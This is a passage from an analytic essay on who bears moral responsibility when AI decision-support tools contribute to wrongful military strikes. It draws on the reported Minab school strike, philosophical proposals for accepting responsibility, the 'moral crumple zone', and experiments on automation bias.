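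In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Analysts couldn't update every target record in time. They reportedly began with mobile and more threatening targets, which makes sense if those were the most likely to have moved, but this left fixed sites such as the one in Minab largely unverified. The Pentagon's target-development platform displayed warnings on records that needed fresh verification, but two sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency". Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, also quotes sources who said that bypassing the warnings directly contributed to the strike.

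The site then went into the Maven Smart System with its old classification and came out among the recommended targets for the first day. Staff used to spend hours listing proposed targets and checking how each one served an operation's aims. People involved in the investigation told the Los Angeles Times that Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes. Some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the attack, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials couldn't explain where this expectation came from.

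A Palantir spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data's quality. They added that staff who use such tools often come to understand them in ways that differ from the terms of the contract.

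Specialists in civilian harm might also have caught the mistake. The Biden administration built teams of them after an August 2021 drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians whom the military had misidentified. About 200 people once worked on this mission, according to a ProPublica count cited in Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut about 90 percent of them, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Central Command later refilled a handful of posts to help with the Iran campaign. None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about this site.

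The officials described the strike as the result of many small decisions. The analyst who had noticed the change had no reported power to remove the site from the target list. The commanders who approved the list had that power but, as far as the published accounts show, didn't know the site was a school.

### Missing owners and owners who failed

The published accounts don't include a register of duties at Central Command, so any judgement about who was responsible for what is partly a guess. They still suggest that an allocation could have fixed some of these failures but not others.

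| Function | What reportedly happened | Was there an owner? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the target record current | The record still described the school as a military site | Probably an intelligence office, which failed |
| Moving findings from other tools into the database | The 2019 note stayed in a separate tool | None apparent |
| Acting on alerts about old records | Senior commanders bypassed them | Yes, and they overrode the safeguard |
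| Looking for stale data inside Maven | Staff expected the software to do it, and Palantir says this was not its job | None who accepted it |
| Reviewing the risk to civilians | No specialist looked at the site | A team that had lost nearly all its staff |
| Setting the pace of the campaign | Planners had to finalise targets quickly | Political leaders and senior commanders |
| Checking that the faster process still worked | Several safeguards weakened at once | None apparent |

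The 2019 note looks most like a failure of allocation. The analyst observed and recorded the change, and the tool stored the record, but nobody carried the finding into the database used for targeting. Under the no-gap requirement, each handover between functions needs an owner, who would have had to ask where such notes went. The owner would only have needed to know that the two systems were separate and that one contained facts the other lacked, without foreseeing a war with Iran or knowing anything about Minab.

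The effect a register would have had on Maven is harder to judge. If the two people familiar with the contracts are right, an allocation of a sort already existed, because the contracts made the government mainly responsible for its data. But some users believed otherwise, and before the strike each side apparently thought that finding stale records was the other's job. A second document repeating the contract might have made no difference. The requirement's fifth condition, acceptance, is more useful here, because a named officer would have had to confirm that the job was hers. If she had replied that Maven did it, someone could have corrected her before the war. According to one person familiar with the matter, Palantir added a function after the strike that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and it has already caught some anomalies. Software could evidently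 at least assist with the job.

CNN's account of the alerts suggests a different kind of failure. If senior commanders saw warnings that records were years out of date and approved the targets anyway, then people with the authority and a reason to stop the process didn't stop it, and the failure wasn't due to an unassigned function. They may not have known that this site was a school, but they would have known that some of the sites were uncertain. In Naumov and Tao's terms, they were closer to the reviewer who can order a check than to Bob with his straws. A fixed building would have stayed in place during a check, although their orders left no time to check the whole list. United Nations investigators have also concluded that the United States did not do everything feasible to verify the target.

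This account is hard to reconcile with the one about Maven, because staff would have had little reason to rely on Maven to find stale data if the alerts were visible. The commanders may have seen the alerts while staff later in the process didn't, or the alerts may have appeared on so many records that people stopped paying attention. The published reports don't settle this, and it matters for deciding whether the main fault lay in the allocation or in the people who had the job.

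Other sources reject the emphasis on AI. Former military officers and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Semafor (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*) that the human analysts who compile target lists were at fault. They said people overlooked subtle changes in satellite images and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. They thought software would be unlikely to make such an error. Their account fits an early finding, reported by The New York Times (2026), that Central Command officers created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Washington Post (2026) also reported that an intelligence error probably caused the strike.

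Human error probably explains why the record was wrong, but not why nobody caught the error between 2019 and 2026, when there were several opportunities. Safeguards exist to catch such mistakes. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) notes that US forces had come to rely on multiple intelligence sources, on teams that advised on the civilian surroundings, and on confirmation that a target was a lawful military objective. Even if the software worked as intended and every calculation it made was correct, it may have contributed to the strike by letting staff get through a long list so quickly that fewer of these checks could happen.

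### Whether anyone can finish the list

Listing the functions missing at Minab takes a few minutes with hindsight, but an armed force has to list them before the strike, when the omissions are much harder to notice.

Some functions are overlooked because people believe a machine already performs them. If the whole office thinks Maven checks for stale data, nobody asks for a human owner of that check. Other functions are habits that no regulation requires. A clerk who compiled the register from written orders could have left out the civilian-harm review because it was not mandatory, and the register would have looked complete on the day Hegseth cut the teams. The pace of the campaign is hard to assign because the administration demanded the assault. A register kept inside an armed force would probably not list the president and his advisers as owners of anything, even though their demand shortened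 everyone else's work.

Listing the civilian-harm review in the register would not have been enough either. Central Command could have named its one remaining specialist as the owner, but spending only ten minutes on each of the first day's 1,000 targets would have taken her about 167 hours, or about four working weeks. Even with a name in every row, the allocation would have failed the requirement's fourth condition, that an owner has enough time.

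Functions also interact. The eleven functions in the matrix for Christo's case form 55 pairs, and a twelfth would add eleven more. Most pairs need no attention, but it is hard to know in advance which ones do. At Minab, old records were less dangerous while specialists reviewed sites and staff spent hours on a list, and cutting the specialists was less dangerous while staff still had those hours. Different people made these changes over several years, and the officials' account suggests that the combination caused much of the harm. The system safety lead in the matrix would be responsible for these interactions, but she can test only the combinations she thinks of or hears about from others.

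Adding a last row for "everything else", with a general's name beside it, gives every function an owner by definition. But the general can hardly be competent in functions that nobody has identified, and she won't receive information about them. She has a veto over the whole system without the knowledge to use it well. When something unforeseen goes wrong, the force can name her as the person responsible, even though she can truthfully say that no one could have known.

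The last row is more valuable if it gives somebody the job of looking for missing functions. Its owner could ask the people on each side of a contract what they think the other side does, and compare the answers. She could also test the whole process by adding a few sites that are now schools or clinics to a practice target list under their old military descriptions, then checking how many stayed on the list after each stage and who, if anyone, noticed them. If staff said afterwards that they had expected the software to catch these sites, she would have found a function that nobody owned before anyone was killed as a result. If analysts caught the sites when they had two hours but not when they had ten minutes, she would also have evidence that the pace was too fast for the check to work.

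An inquiry can then hold the owner of the last row responsible for whether she ran such exercises, how realistic they were and what she did with the results, without expecting her to have foreseen every failure. She would still miss some functions, because her exercises would cover only the mistakes she had thought to plant. If CNN's sources are right, the commanders at Minab bypassed the alerts under the pressure of a real war, so such an exercise might have shown that the alerts worked well.

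## Whether being named makes a person responsible

Even if an armed force fills every row of its register, naming people there does not by itself make them morally responsible for what goes wrong. If a clerk entered an army cook as the owner of the translation software without telling him, nobody would think the cook had to answer for Christo's death. The requirement's fifth condition, acceptance, is more promising, because people can take on new duties by agreeing to them, as when someone promises to collect a neighbour's child from school. Several philosophers have asked whether a person could take on responsibility in a similar way for harm that would otherwise be nobody's fault.

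### A blank check from the commander

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2013), Champagne and Tonkens accept most of Sparrow's argument, including his view that it is unfair to blame the programmers and pointless to blame the robot. But they think he overlooked the possibility that a president or general could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do, even if this agreement is her only connection to their actions. They call this "blank check" responsibility.

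Champagne and Tonkens argue that some connections exist only because people agree on them, such as the one between the word "chair" and actual chairs. Scapegoating creates a connection of this kind, since a group decides that someone will bear the blame for what she didn't do. It is unfair because the choice is arbitrary and she has not consented. They think the unfairness disappears if she consents beforehand, knowing that the robots may act in ways nobody can predict. Accepting responsibility would be a condition of her office, so she would give up some freedom in return for its prestige, and she would also receive the praise if the robots behaved well. Champagne and Tonkens compare her to a ship's captain, who takes the blame for her officers' conduct even when no clear chain of causes leads back to her.

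A commander who faced punishment for what the robots did would have a strong reason to make sure they behaved properly. Champagne and Tonkens conclude that if nobody is willing to sign to accept this responsibility, nobody should deploy the robots. They do not endorse such weapons, and they suggest asking serving officers whether they would accept these terms.

Champagne and Tonkens's argument concerns robots that choose their own ends and can disobey orders. They set aside existing semi-autonomous systems because the people who program or activate those systems are already responsible. An AI-DSS is even less like the robots they imagine than those systems are. A commander using one would need to accept responsibility in advance only for errors that nobody involved could have foreseen or prevented.

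### Accepting a duty to answer

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener proposed a more modest kind of acceptance in 2022, in which people can make themselves answerable for harm caused by AI without becoming liable to blame or punishment for it. An answerable person owes the victims an explanation, and may also owe them an apology, continued concern for their welfare and steps to prevent a repetition. She can take this on before or after the harm.

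Kiener builds on David Owens's account of promises. A promise gives the person who receives it some control over what the other person owes her, because she can insist that he keep it or release him from it. Kiener argues that victims have a similar interest in being able to demand an answer. A kind official might explain the strike to Christo's family without owing them anything, but they would then depend on his kindness. If he owes them an explanation, they can insist on it or decide that they don't want it. Saying that he owes them one also acknowledges that somebody harmed a person, while treating the death as a misfortune does not.

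Kiener argues that the family's need isn't enough to create this duty unless someone accepts it, because wanting a person to have an obligation doesn't give her one. A man may badly want his neighbour to be obliged to paint his house, but that doesn't oblige her to do it. Even where people already have some duty to help, it may be unclear which of them the family should approach, and a person who comes forward settles this.

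Kiener limits this power to people who took part in developing or using the system. Their answers are worth more the closer they were to the harm and the more they contributed to it. A stranger who claimed responsibility might insult the family, or draw attention away from the people who should answer. Kiener admits that people may stay silent, but thinks this can be wrong when the harm is severe and nobody else can come forward. He would therefore allow institutions to make answerability a condition of certain posts.

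### The moral gambit

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, also writing in 2022, want people to accept more than a duty to explain. They describe a "moral gambit" in which the people who design, develop or use an autonomous weapon know it may do something nobody intended, go ahead in the hope that it won't, and accept moral responsibility if it does.

Taddeo and Blanchard criticise the blank check for choosing the responsible person by rank, which could make her a scapegoat. They want each person to accept praise or blame as a judgement on her own character. An armed force therefore can't order anyone to take this gambit or attach it to a post. The person must understand the risks and be free to decide against using the weapon. The institution must support her with interpretable software, tests of how predictable it is, traceable records of its development, a way to correct mistakes,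 and regular audits.

Even on these conditions, Taddeo and Blanchard permit the gambit only for weapons that are not meant to kill. With a lethal weapon, the person taking the risk would be gambling with other people's lives. Civilians are entitled not to be attacked at all. Soldiers may accept that the enemy can kill them, but only within rules that don't allow for deaths caused by a weapon's unintended behaviour.

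Their definition of an autonomous weapon excludes software that only advises, but this reason is also relevant to decision support. The analyst who confirms Christo's score may be willing to live with a mistake, but Christo has not agreed to the risk of one. Her willingness can affect who answers for the strike, but not whether the risk to him was acceptable.

### Accepting blame and deserving it

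Kiener's main objection to the blank check is that a person deserves blame only if she is at fault. He uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will probably feel terrible, and he owes the parents more than a bystander does. But it would be false to say that he drove badly, even if he had signed a paper that morning accepting blame for any accident. Likewise, the commander's signature can't make her blameworthy if she is not at fault, and if she is at fault, she deserves blame without it.

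Champagne and Tonkens expect critics to say that a person must have helped cause an act before she can be morally responsible for it. They answer that automated warfare may be a good reason to give up this assumption. This doesn't address Kiener's objection, which is about fault. The lorry driver caused the child's death without being at fault.

Another possible basis for holding a named commander responsible is strict liability, under which the law penalises people without proof of fault. Kiener thinks this is the wrong model for war crimes. Strict liability is mostly for minor offences that carry little stigma. It also usually makes those who gain most from a risky activity liable for the harm it causes, and a commander is rarely the main beneficiary of a war. Her agreement to accept liability makes this only slightly fairer, because she signs before she can know what she will be liable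 for. It would be fairer if she could refuse particular uses of the weapon, but then nobody might accept responsibility for them.

A limited version of the blank check survives this criticism. An officer can agree to give up her command after a disaster whether or not it was her fault, just as someone who loses a bet pays up without having done anything wrong. Champagne and Tonkens list loss of office among the possible penalties, along with fines and imprisonment. But a prison sentence for a war crime implies guilt in a way that losing a command need not, so imposing one on a blameless officer would be unjust even if she had agreed to it.

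The moral gambit faces the same difficulty, because Taddeo and Blanchard want blame to be a judgement on a person's character. If a person accepts a reasonable risk and has bad luck, the outcome does not reveal a fault in her character. If the risk was reckless, she deserves blame whether or not she accepted it. Her acceptance is still evidence that she knew about the risk, so she can't later claim that nobody told her.

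Kiener's own proposal avoids the problem because a person can be answerable for an outcome without being guilty of it. A captain who was asleep when her ship ran aground must explain what orders she left, but she may have done everything she should have.

Accepting a function can also affect blame, because it creates duties, and neglecting them is a fault. If an officer agrees to have the translation software tested on the local dialect and never does, she is to blame for the omission, but she would not have been if the job had been someone else's. The no-gap requirement is therefore easier to defend if it means that people must accept tasks they can perform than if it means that they must accept responsibility for every possible result.

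### Signing under orders

Soldiers work in a hierarchy, and a captain whose colonel hands her a form to sign may not feel free to refuse. Champagne and Tonkens reply that someone forced to sign is not liable, and that whoever forced her arguably is. They would also let officers formally record whether they were willing to deploy the weapon and whether they accepted any responsibility for the results.

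This works well when the pressure comes from an identifiable superior. If the captain writes "signed on the colonel's orders, without test results", an investigator knows to question the colonel. It works less well when nobody makes a threat but officers know that those who refuse such posts don't get promoted. Champagne and Tonkens make accepting responsibility a non-negotiable condition of high office. That may be fair to a general with other career options, but a junior analyst has much less choice. Taddeo and Blanchard's stricter conditions protect her better, although they would probably exclude many of the people who operate these systems.

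How freely the analyst must accept a responsibility depends on what it is. Soldiers have many duties they did not choose, and few people think it unjust that a sentry must explain why he left his post. An armed force can therefore require the analyst to explain her decisions, provided she can also say what she lacked. But it can't use a signature obtained under pressure as evidence that she freely took on the risk of killing civilians. A record of her unwillingness would not excuse her if she knowingly confirmed a civilian as a fighter.

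### The moral crumple zone

A register could also make it easier to blame the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, analysed several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. She uses "moral crumple zone" to describe how people wrongly attribute responsibility to someone who had limited control over such a system. The operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of an Air France airliner were in this position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, the moral version protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

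In Christo's case, the nearest operator is the analyst, who had three minutes and no translator. Everyone can see her name beside the confirmed score, but the reasons for the time limit may be in a file that nobody opens. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) warns that organisations seeking short-term efficiency can reduce people to clicking buttons, and that decision-makers under stress may leave moral responsibility to a system that seems objective. The analyst could then believe that the machine made the decision, while her superiors insist that she did.

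Champagne and Tonkens answer the charge of scapegoating by describing their proposal as "vouching for" the weapon rather than pointing fingers. The person who signs is senior and willing. This protects the analyst, but a general can also be a crumple zone who takes the blame for others. Her consent removes the injustice to her, but it doesn't make anyone else answer for their part. If she resigns the day after the strike and the ministry closes its inquiry, the supplier never has to explain its tests.

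A better reply is that one person's responsibility doesn't reduce another's. *AI and Responsibility*, a later paper by Kiener, argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. On that view, the ministry would be wrong to stop after finding one responsible person. In 2022, however, Kiener had suggested that people who deny that gaps exist could see accepting responsibility as *transferring* it from a group with unclear shares to one main holder. This would be dangerous in a military register, because the others could think the transfer released them from responsibility.

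It also matters whom the institution asks to accept responsibility. *Closing the Responsibility Gap* proposes that when nobody seems responsible for a harm, responsibility should go primarily to people who had a certain kind of control beforehand and expected to benefit personally. By that standard, the supplier and the officials who bought its software would be much stronger candidates in Christo's case than an analyst on a night shift.

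### A signature on an incomplete form

Suppose a supplier's tests find that 12 of every 100 people its tool identifies as fighters are civilians. The procurement office removes this figure from the papers it sends to a targeting officer, leaving only the statement that the tool passed its tests. She signs a line reading "I accept responsibility for the use of this tool in my section." Over the next two months the tool identifies 200 people, about 24 of whom are probably civilians. One of these civilians is a schoolteacher. Her staff follow every procedure and accept the identification, and a strike kills him.

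Her signature shows that she knew her section would use the tool and agreed to supervise its use. She therefore owes investigators and the teacher's family an account of why her staff relied on it and what they checked. She also had duties from the day she signed, so if analysts warned her that the tool kept picking out the wrong people and she did nothing, she is at fault for that, whatever the procurement office concealed.

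The officer's signature does not establish that she accepted a 12 percent risk. Champagne and Tonkens require her to be "sufficiently informed", and she was not. They compare acceptance to informed consent, and a patient who agrees to an operation does not accept dangers that the surgeon hid from her. The officer does not meet Taddeo and Blanchard's conditions either, and under Naumov and Tao's knowledge test she is not responsible for the mistake if she had no way to discover it. She could have refused to sign, but her papers gave her no more reason to refuse this tool than one that was wrong once in a thousand cases.

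The person who signed is to blame if the form had an empty box marked "error rate", because the box gave her a reason to ask for the figure and she signed without it. The people who removed the figure are more to blame. Champagne and Tonkens place responsibility on whoever forces a person to sign, and the same principle should apply to whoever deceives her. If she asked and the procurement office lied, she did what she could, and her signature mainly helps an investigator find out who misled her.

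After she learns the true figure, she can still go to the teacher's family, tell them what happened and apologise for her section's part in it. On Kiener's account, this would be more than a polite gesture, because the family could then hold her to the duties she had taken on. Her apology would not be an admission that she knew about the risk, and the ministry should not treat it as one.

### Which gaps acceptance can close

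Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe four responsibility gaps. Acceptance helps most with the gap in active responsibility, where people are unaware of their duties to prevent harm or unable to fulfil them. An officer who has accepted responsibility for the dialect tests knows that they are her job, but signing does not give her the staff and authority she needs to carry them out.

Acceptance can close only part of the gap in public accountability. It gives a parliamentary committee someone to summon, but the targeting officer can't give the committee an error rate that nobody gave her. The moral accountability gap, in which people can't explain their own conduct, also remains partly open. The officer can explain why she trusted the tool, but not why it classified the teacher as a fighter.

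Accepting responsibility can't by itself close the culpability gap. It can narrow the gap by giving people duties they can be blamed for neglecting, and by making it harder for them to plead ignorance. But when everyone has carried out those duties and a civilian still dies, nobody deserves blame, not even the person who signed, though someone can still owe the family an explanation.

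## Whether the named person has real control

An officer who has freely accepted a function may still be unable to change what happens. In Christo's case, the analyst could reject the score of seven, but with three minutes and no translator she had little chance of finding a reason to. The chief of operations could lengthen the review, but he wouldn't if nobody told him what analysts were missing. A register would correctly record that both had authority, but they had control only if their judgement could affect the strike.

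### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners and diplomats often call for "meaningful human control" over weapons without defining it. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio, who co-wrote the analysis of four responsibility gaps, and the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control. They built on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that a person controls her conduct if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that she has made her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this theory from one person to a whole system of people and machines.

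The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Suppose a force intends to attack a building because fighters use it. If the fighters leave and a clinic moves in, the reason for the attack is gone, and a system that meets the condition will drop the building from the target list. Software might detect the change, an analyst might check for it, or a rule might remove old entries automatically.

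Under the *tracing* condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be able to understand, what it can do. That person must also recognise that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires anyone to press a button, so an autonomous weapon in a small area without civilians might satisfy both. Decision support might fail both even if a person approves every target. It fails the tracking condition if the analyst would have approved the building whether or not the clinic had moved in. It fails the tracing condition if the engineers understand the model but don't know that anyone will hold them responsible for a strike, while the commander expects to answer for it but can't understand the model.

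The no-gap requirement already covers much of what real control involves. Authority, information and time help an owner respond to reasons, while competence and acceptance help an inquiry trace the outcome to her. The tracking condition adds a practical test of whether changing a fact that ought to matter changes anything else. For example, trials might show that analysts miss most mistakes when they have only three minutes for a review. If the chief of operations would keep that limit whatever the trials showed, the process doesn't respond to the reasons for having a review.

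Deciding which reasons should count is harder. A commander in a hurry has a reason to want fewer checks, and a system that drops them on request responds very well to that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven specify *moral* reasons, so the danger to civilians has to count, but their conditions don't determine how many missed clinics are too many. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, Longo (2026) similarly argues that people must be able to understand, contest and answer for what drone swarms do in disaster response. He warns that operators can keep formal responsibility while losing the practical means to interrupt a system or disagree with it.

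### Random advice about whom to kill

How much real control the person who approves targets has depends largely on whether she would act differently if the software were wrong. Researchers can test this by giving people bad advice.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked participants to imagine directing a drone over 12 sites. The researchers first showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike so that participants would take the task seriously. At each site, eight aerial photographs appeared for 650 milliseconds each, half with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible then agreed or disagreed with them at random. Participants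 could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

| | Undergraduates in a laboratory | US adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Missile decisions that went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

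When the robot agreed, participants kept their answer about 98 percent of the time. When it disagreed, they were more likely to reverse their answer if they were unsure. In the laboratory, those who reversed an answer had rated their confidence in it at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. A humanlike appearance made little difference, since online participants still reversed 65 percent of the answers disputed by a machine that gave its advice in a text box. Participants were more reluctant to change an answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian.

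Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble real military procedures, and they call for studies with military personnel. A targeting analyst has training, colleagues and other evidence, whereas these participants had only a fading memory of a symbol. The lack of feedback is more realistic, though, since participants never learned whether they had been right, and a targeting officer may not learn who was in the building either.

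### Identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used a task closer to a military job in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, a preprint of an article they published in 2024. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds, participants completed ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they could change their answer after receiving a recommendation attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the recommendation was correct.

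Participants switched their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. People who knew a little about AI were the most willing to follow it. After adjusting for other differences, Horowitz and Kahn estimate that this group's chance of switching on an AI's advice peaked at 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for people with the least background in AI and 16 percent for those with the most. They suggest that people with a little knowledge overestimate how well they understand the technology. This might worry an army that gives its analysts a short introductory course, but the study compared people whose knowledge of AI already differed and did not train anyone.

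The 23 percent includes rounds in which the adviser agreed and there was little reason to switch, so it is not comparable with the 58 percent in Holbrook's laboratory. Switching wasn't always a mistake, because the advice was right half the time.

Horowitz and Kahn defended testing the general public by arguing that relatively junior personnel do this kind of work and that there was no reason to expect them to perform differently from the public. A later experiment gives some reason to doubt this. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same exercise to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets switched a little over half as often. The paper's summary tables give rates of 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for the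 public, while its main comparison gives 6.5 and 11.6 percent.

The cadets also paid more attention to whether the adviser had been through testing. They switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when the researchers described it as extensively tested and 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. For the public, the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Kahn and colleagues conclude that military education and experience with AI may lead to better-judged trust, but say they cannot prove this.

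The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, which is barely better than guessing. A person who is guessing has little reason to stick to her first answer. The cadets may therefore have resisted bad advice because they could identify the aircraft. If so, their advantage might disappear with unfamiliar evidence, such as a message in a dialect they can't read.

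The cadets' attention to testing could also work against them. In the experiment, the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. The cadets sensibly trusted it more, but they could not have known that the label did not indicate greater accuracy. An officer who has learned to rely on test results is no safer if a procurement office removes the error rate from her papers, and may be more trusting as a result.

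These cadets resemble trained staff more closely than the other participants do, but they were students completing a 12-minute survey for a tiny amount of course credit, with no commander waiting for an answer and no queue of further targets. Fewer than half of those invited took part.

*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decision-making, is more reassuring. Its participants received ethical advice from either a robot or a human. Several distrusted a computer on moral questions, and nobody with the robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, though people aren't always aware of what has influenced them. One participant considered the AI "useful for intel" but did not trust it for advice. Software such as Maven presents most of its output as intelligence, so an officer might reject a machine's advice on whether a strike is right but accept its identification of the people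 in a building as fighters.

All of these studies concern recommendations. Automation bias also includes errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. An experiment in which the adviser always makes a recommendation can't measure these errors. Central Command staff who expected Maven to flag stale records were vulnerable to them.

### How much the person adds

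In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018), engineers at Tel Aviv University, propose a way to measure how much a person contributes when working with a machine. They separate *role responsibility*, the duties for which a person is accountable and which a register assigns, from *causal responsibility*, the person's actual influence on the outcome. They estimate causal responsibility from how well the outcome could be predicted using the machine's output alone.

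Let *Y* be the machine's output and *Z* the outcome, here whether the force attacks. The human share is

*H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

*H*(*Z*) is the entropy of the outcome, which measures its uncertainty in bits. If the force attacks with probability *p*, it equals −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). It is 1 bit when an attack is as likely as not, and 0 when the outcome is certain. *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know the machine's output. The share is 0 if the output determines the outcome and 1 if it gives no information about it.

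Suppose the software recommends attacking half of the sites it examines and sparing the other half, and an analyst follows it 95 percent of the time in both cases. The force still attacks half of the sites, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. Once one knows the recommendation, the only remaining uncertainty is whether this is one of the 5 percent of cases in which she departs from it:

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29

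Her share is therefore about 0.29. If she follows the software 99 percent of the time, it falls to about 0.08. The share is larger than the proportion of recommendations she overturns because it measures uncertainty, and overturning even a few makes the outcome much harder to predict.

Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a weapon whose operator makes the final decision on every attack. They assume that she is perfectly rational, knows how good the machine is, and combines its classification with evidence of her own. If the machine is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from other objects, on a standard scale of sensitivity, her share of the influence falls below 20 percent. The result is the same whether she must authorise each attack or can only abort it, because she has the same information in both cases. The model ignores time, which would matter a great deal to an operator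 who has seconds to abort. The model also shows that an operator can have little influence without being lazy, since a conscientious person who knows that the machine is better will usually defer to it.

Her share can rise if she and the designers disagree about how bad different mistakes are. Even with a machine three times as sensitive as she is, a very large disagreement raises her share from under 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent, because the machine's recommendations no longer suit her aims. This fits Zeiser's concern about software that incorporates values its user has not endorsed. An analyst who thinks a threshold of seven puts too many civilians at risk has a reason to depart from it, if she knows how the designers chose it.

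### Why the measure is not one of blame

Suppose two analysts each overrule the software 5 percent of the time, but one corrects all of its mistakes and changes nothing else, while the other overrules it at random. If the software errs equally often in both directions, both analysts have a share of 0.29, even though the first saves lives and the second introduces new errors. An analyst who ignored the software and tossed a coin in every case would have a share of 1. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), which applies the model to an alarm system in a dairy, confirms that the share reaches 1 when the operator's choice is independent of the system's output.

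The measure is similarly misleading about Holbrook's laboratory participants, who ended up with the robot's answer in about 79 percent of cases. If the robot's answers were evenly divided between enemies and civilians, and participants treated both kinds alike, the participants' share was about 0.75. By this measure, they contributed a great deal, even though deferring to the robot's random advice had made them much less accurate.

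Overruling a machine can also be disastrous. According to Kahn and colleagues, when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification. The crew had a large influence on the outcome, and deferring to the system would have been better.

A low share doesn't settle whether someone is at fault either. An analyst may follow the software because she has checked its recommendations and found them sound, or because she no longer checks them. The measure is also an average over many cases, so it can't establish what she did about Christo. An inquiry needs to know what she saw, what else she could have checked and whether she had a reason to doubt the score.

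An armed force could also overstate its analysts' control by measuring the wrong set of cases. Suppose analysts see only people whom the software has flagged as fighters. The software's output is then the same for everyone on the list, so it can't account for any difference in what happens to them. If analysts approve 99 names and reject one, the formula attributes all of the variation within the list to the analysts and gives them a share of 1. A meaningful calculation has to include the people the software did not flag.

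A named owner's control should be measured, because the owner's own impression of it may be wrong. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) reports experiments in which people's sense of responsibility did not depend mainly on how much they had contributed. An analyst could therefore sincerely tell an inquiry that she was in control when she had almost no effect on the outcome.

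### Seconds for each name

Trained crews sometimes defer to machines, with fatal results. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot's tracking and identification systems contributed to three deaths. They describe a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by a habit of relying on the automatic settings. It is much harder to find out how targeting staff use an AI-DSS. Nadibaidze and colleagues note that without privileged access it is difficult to identify the system's precise role in a particular use of force.

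In the best-known claim, an Israeli source told +972 Magazine in April 2024 that he spent about 20 seconds on each Lavender target. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues also doubt the claim about seconds, calling it "likely incorrect" in a footnote that cites a 2024 report by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin. They think the use of Lavender instead reflected how much confidence in an identification Israel's commanders required before a strike.

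Both accounts could be partly true. A rule can require independent examination that some units do not follow, and the 20 seconds might have been the final step of a longer process for some targets and the only human check for others. The source was anonymous, and the military had an interest in denying the claim. Records of how long each file stayed open and what the reviewer looked at would be better evidence than either account.

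If Kahn and colleagues are right, the commanders who decided how much confidence was enough had more control over who became a target than the reviewer did. If the source is right, the reviewer had hardly any control. Either way, blaming only the reviewer would make that person a moral crumple zone.

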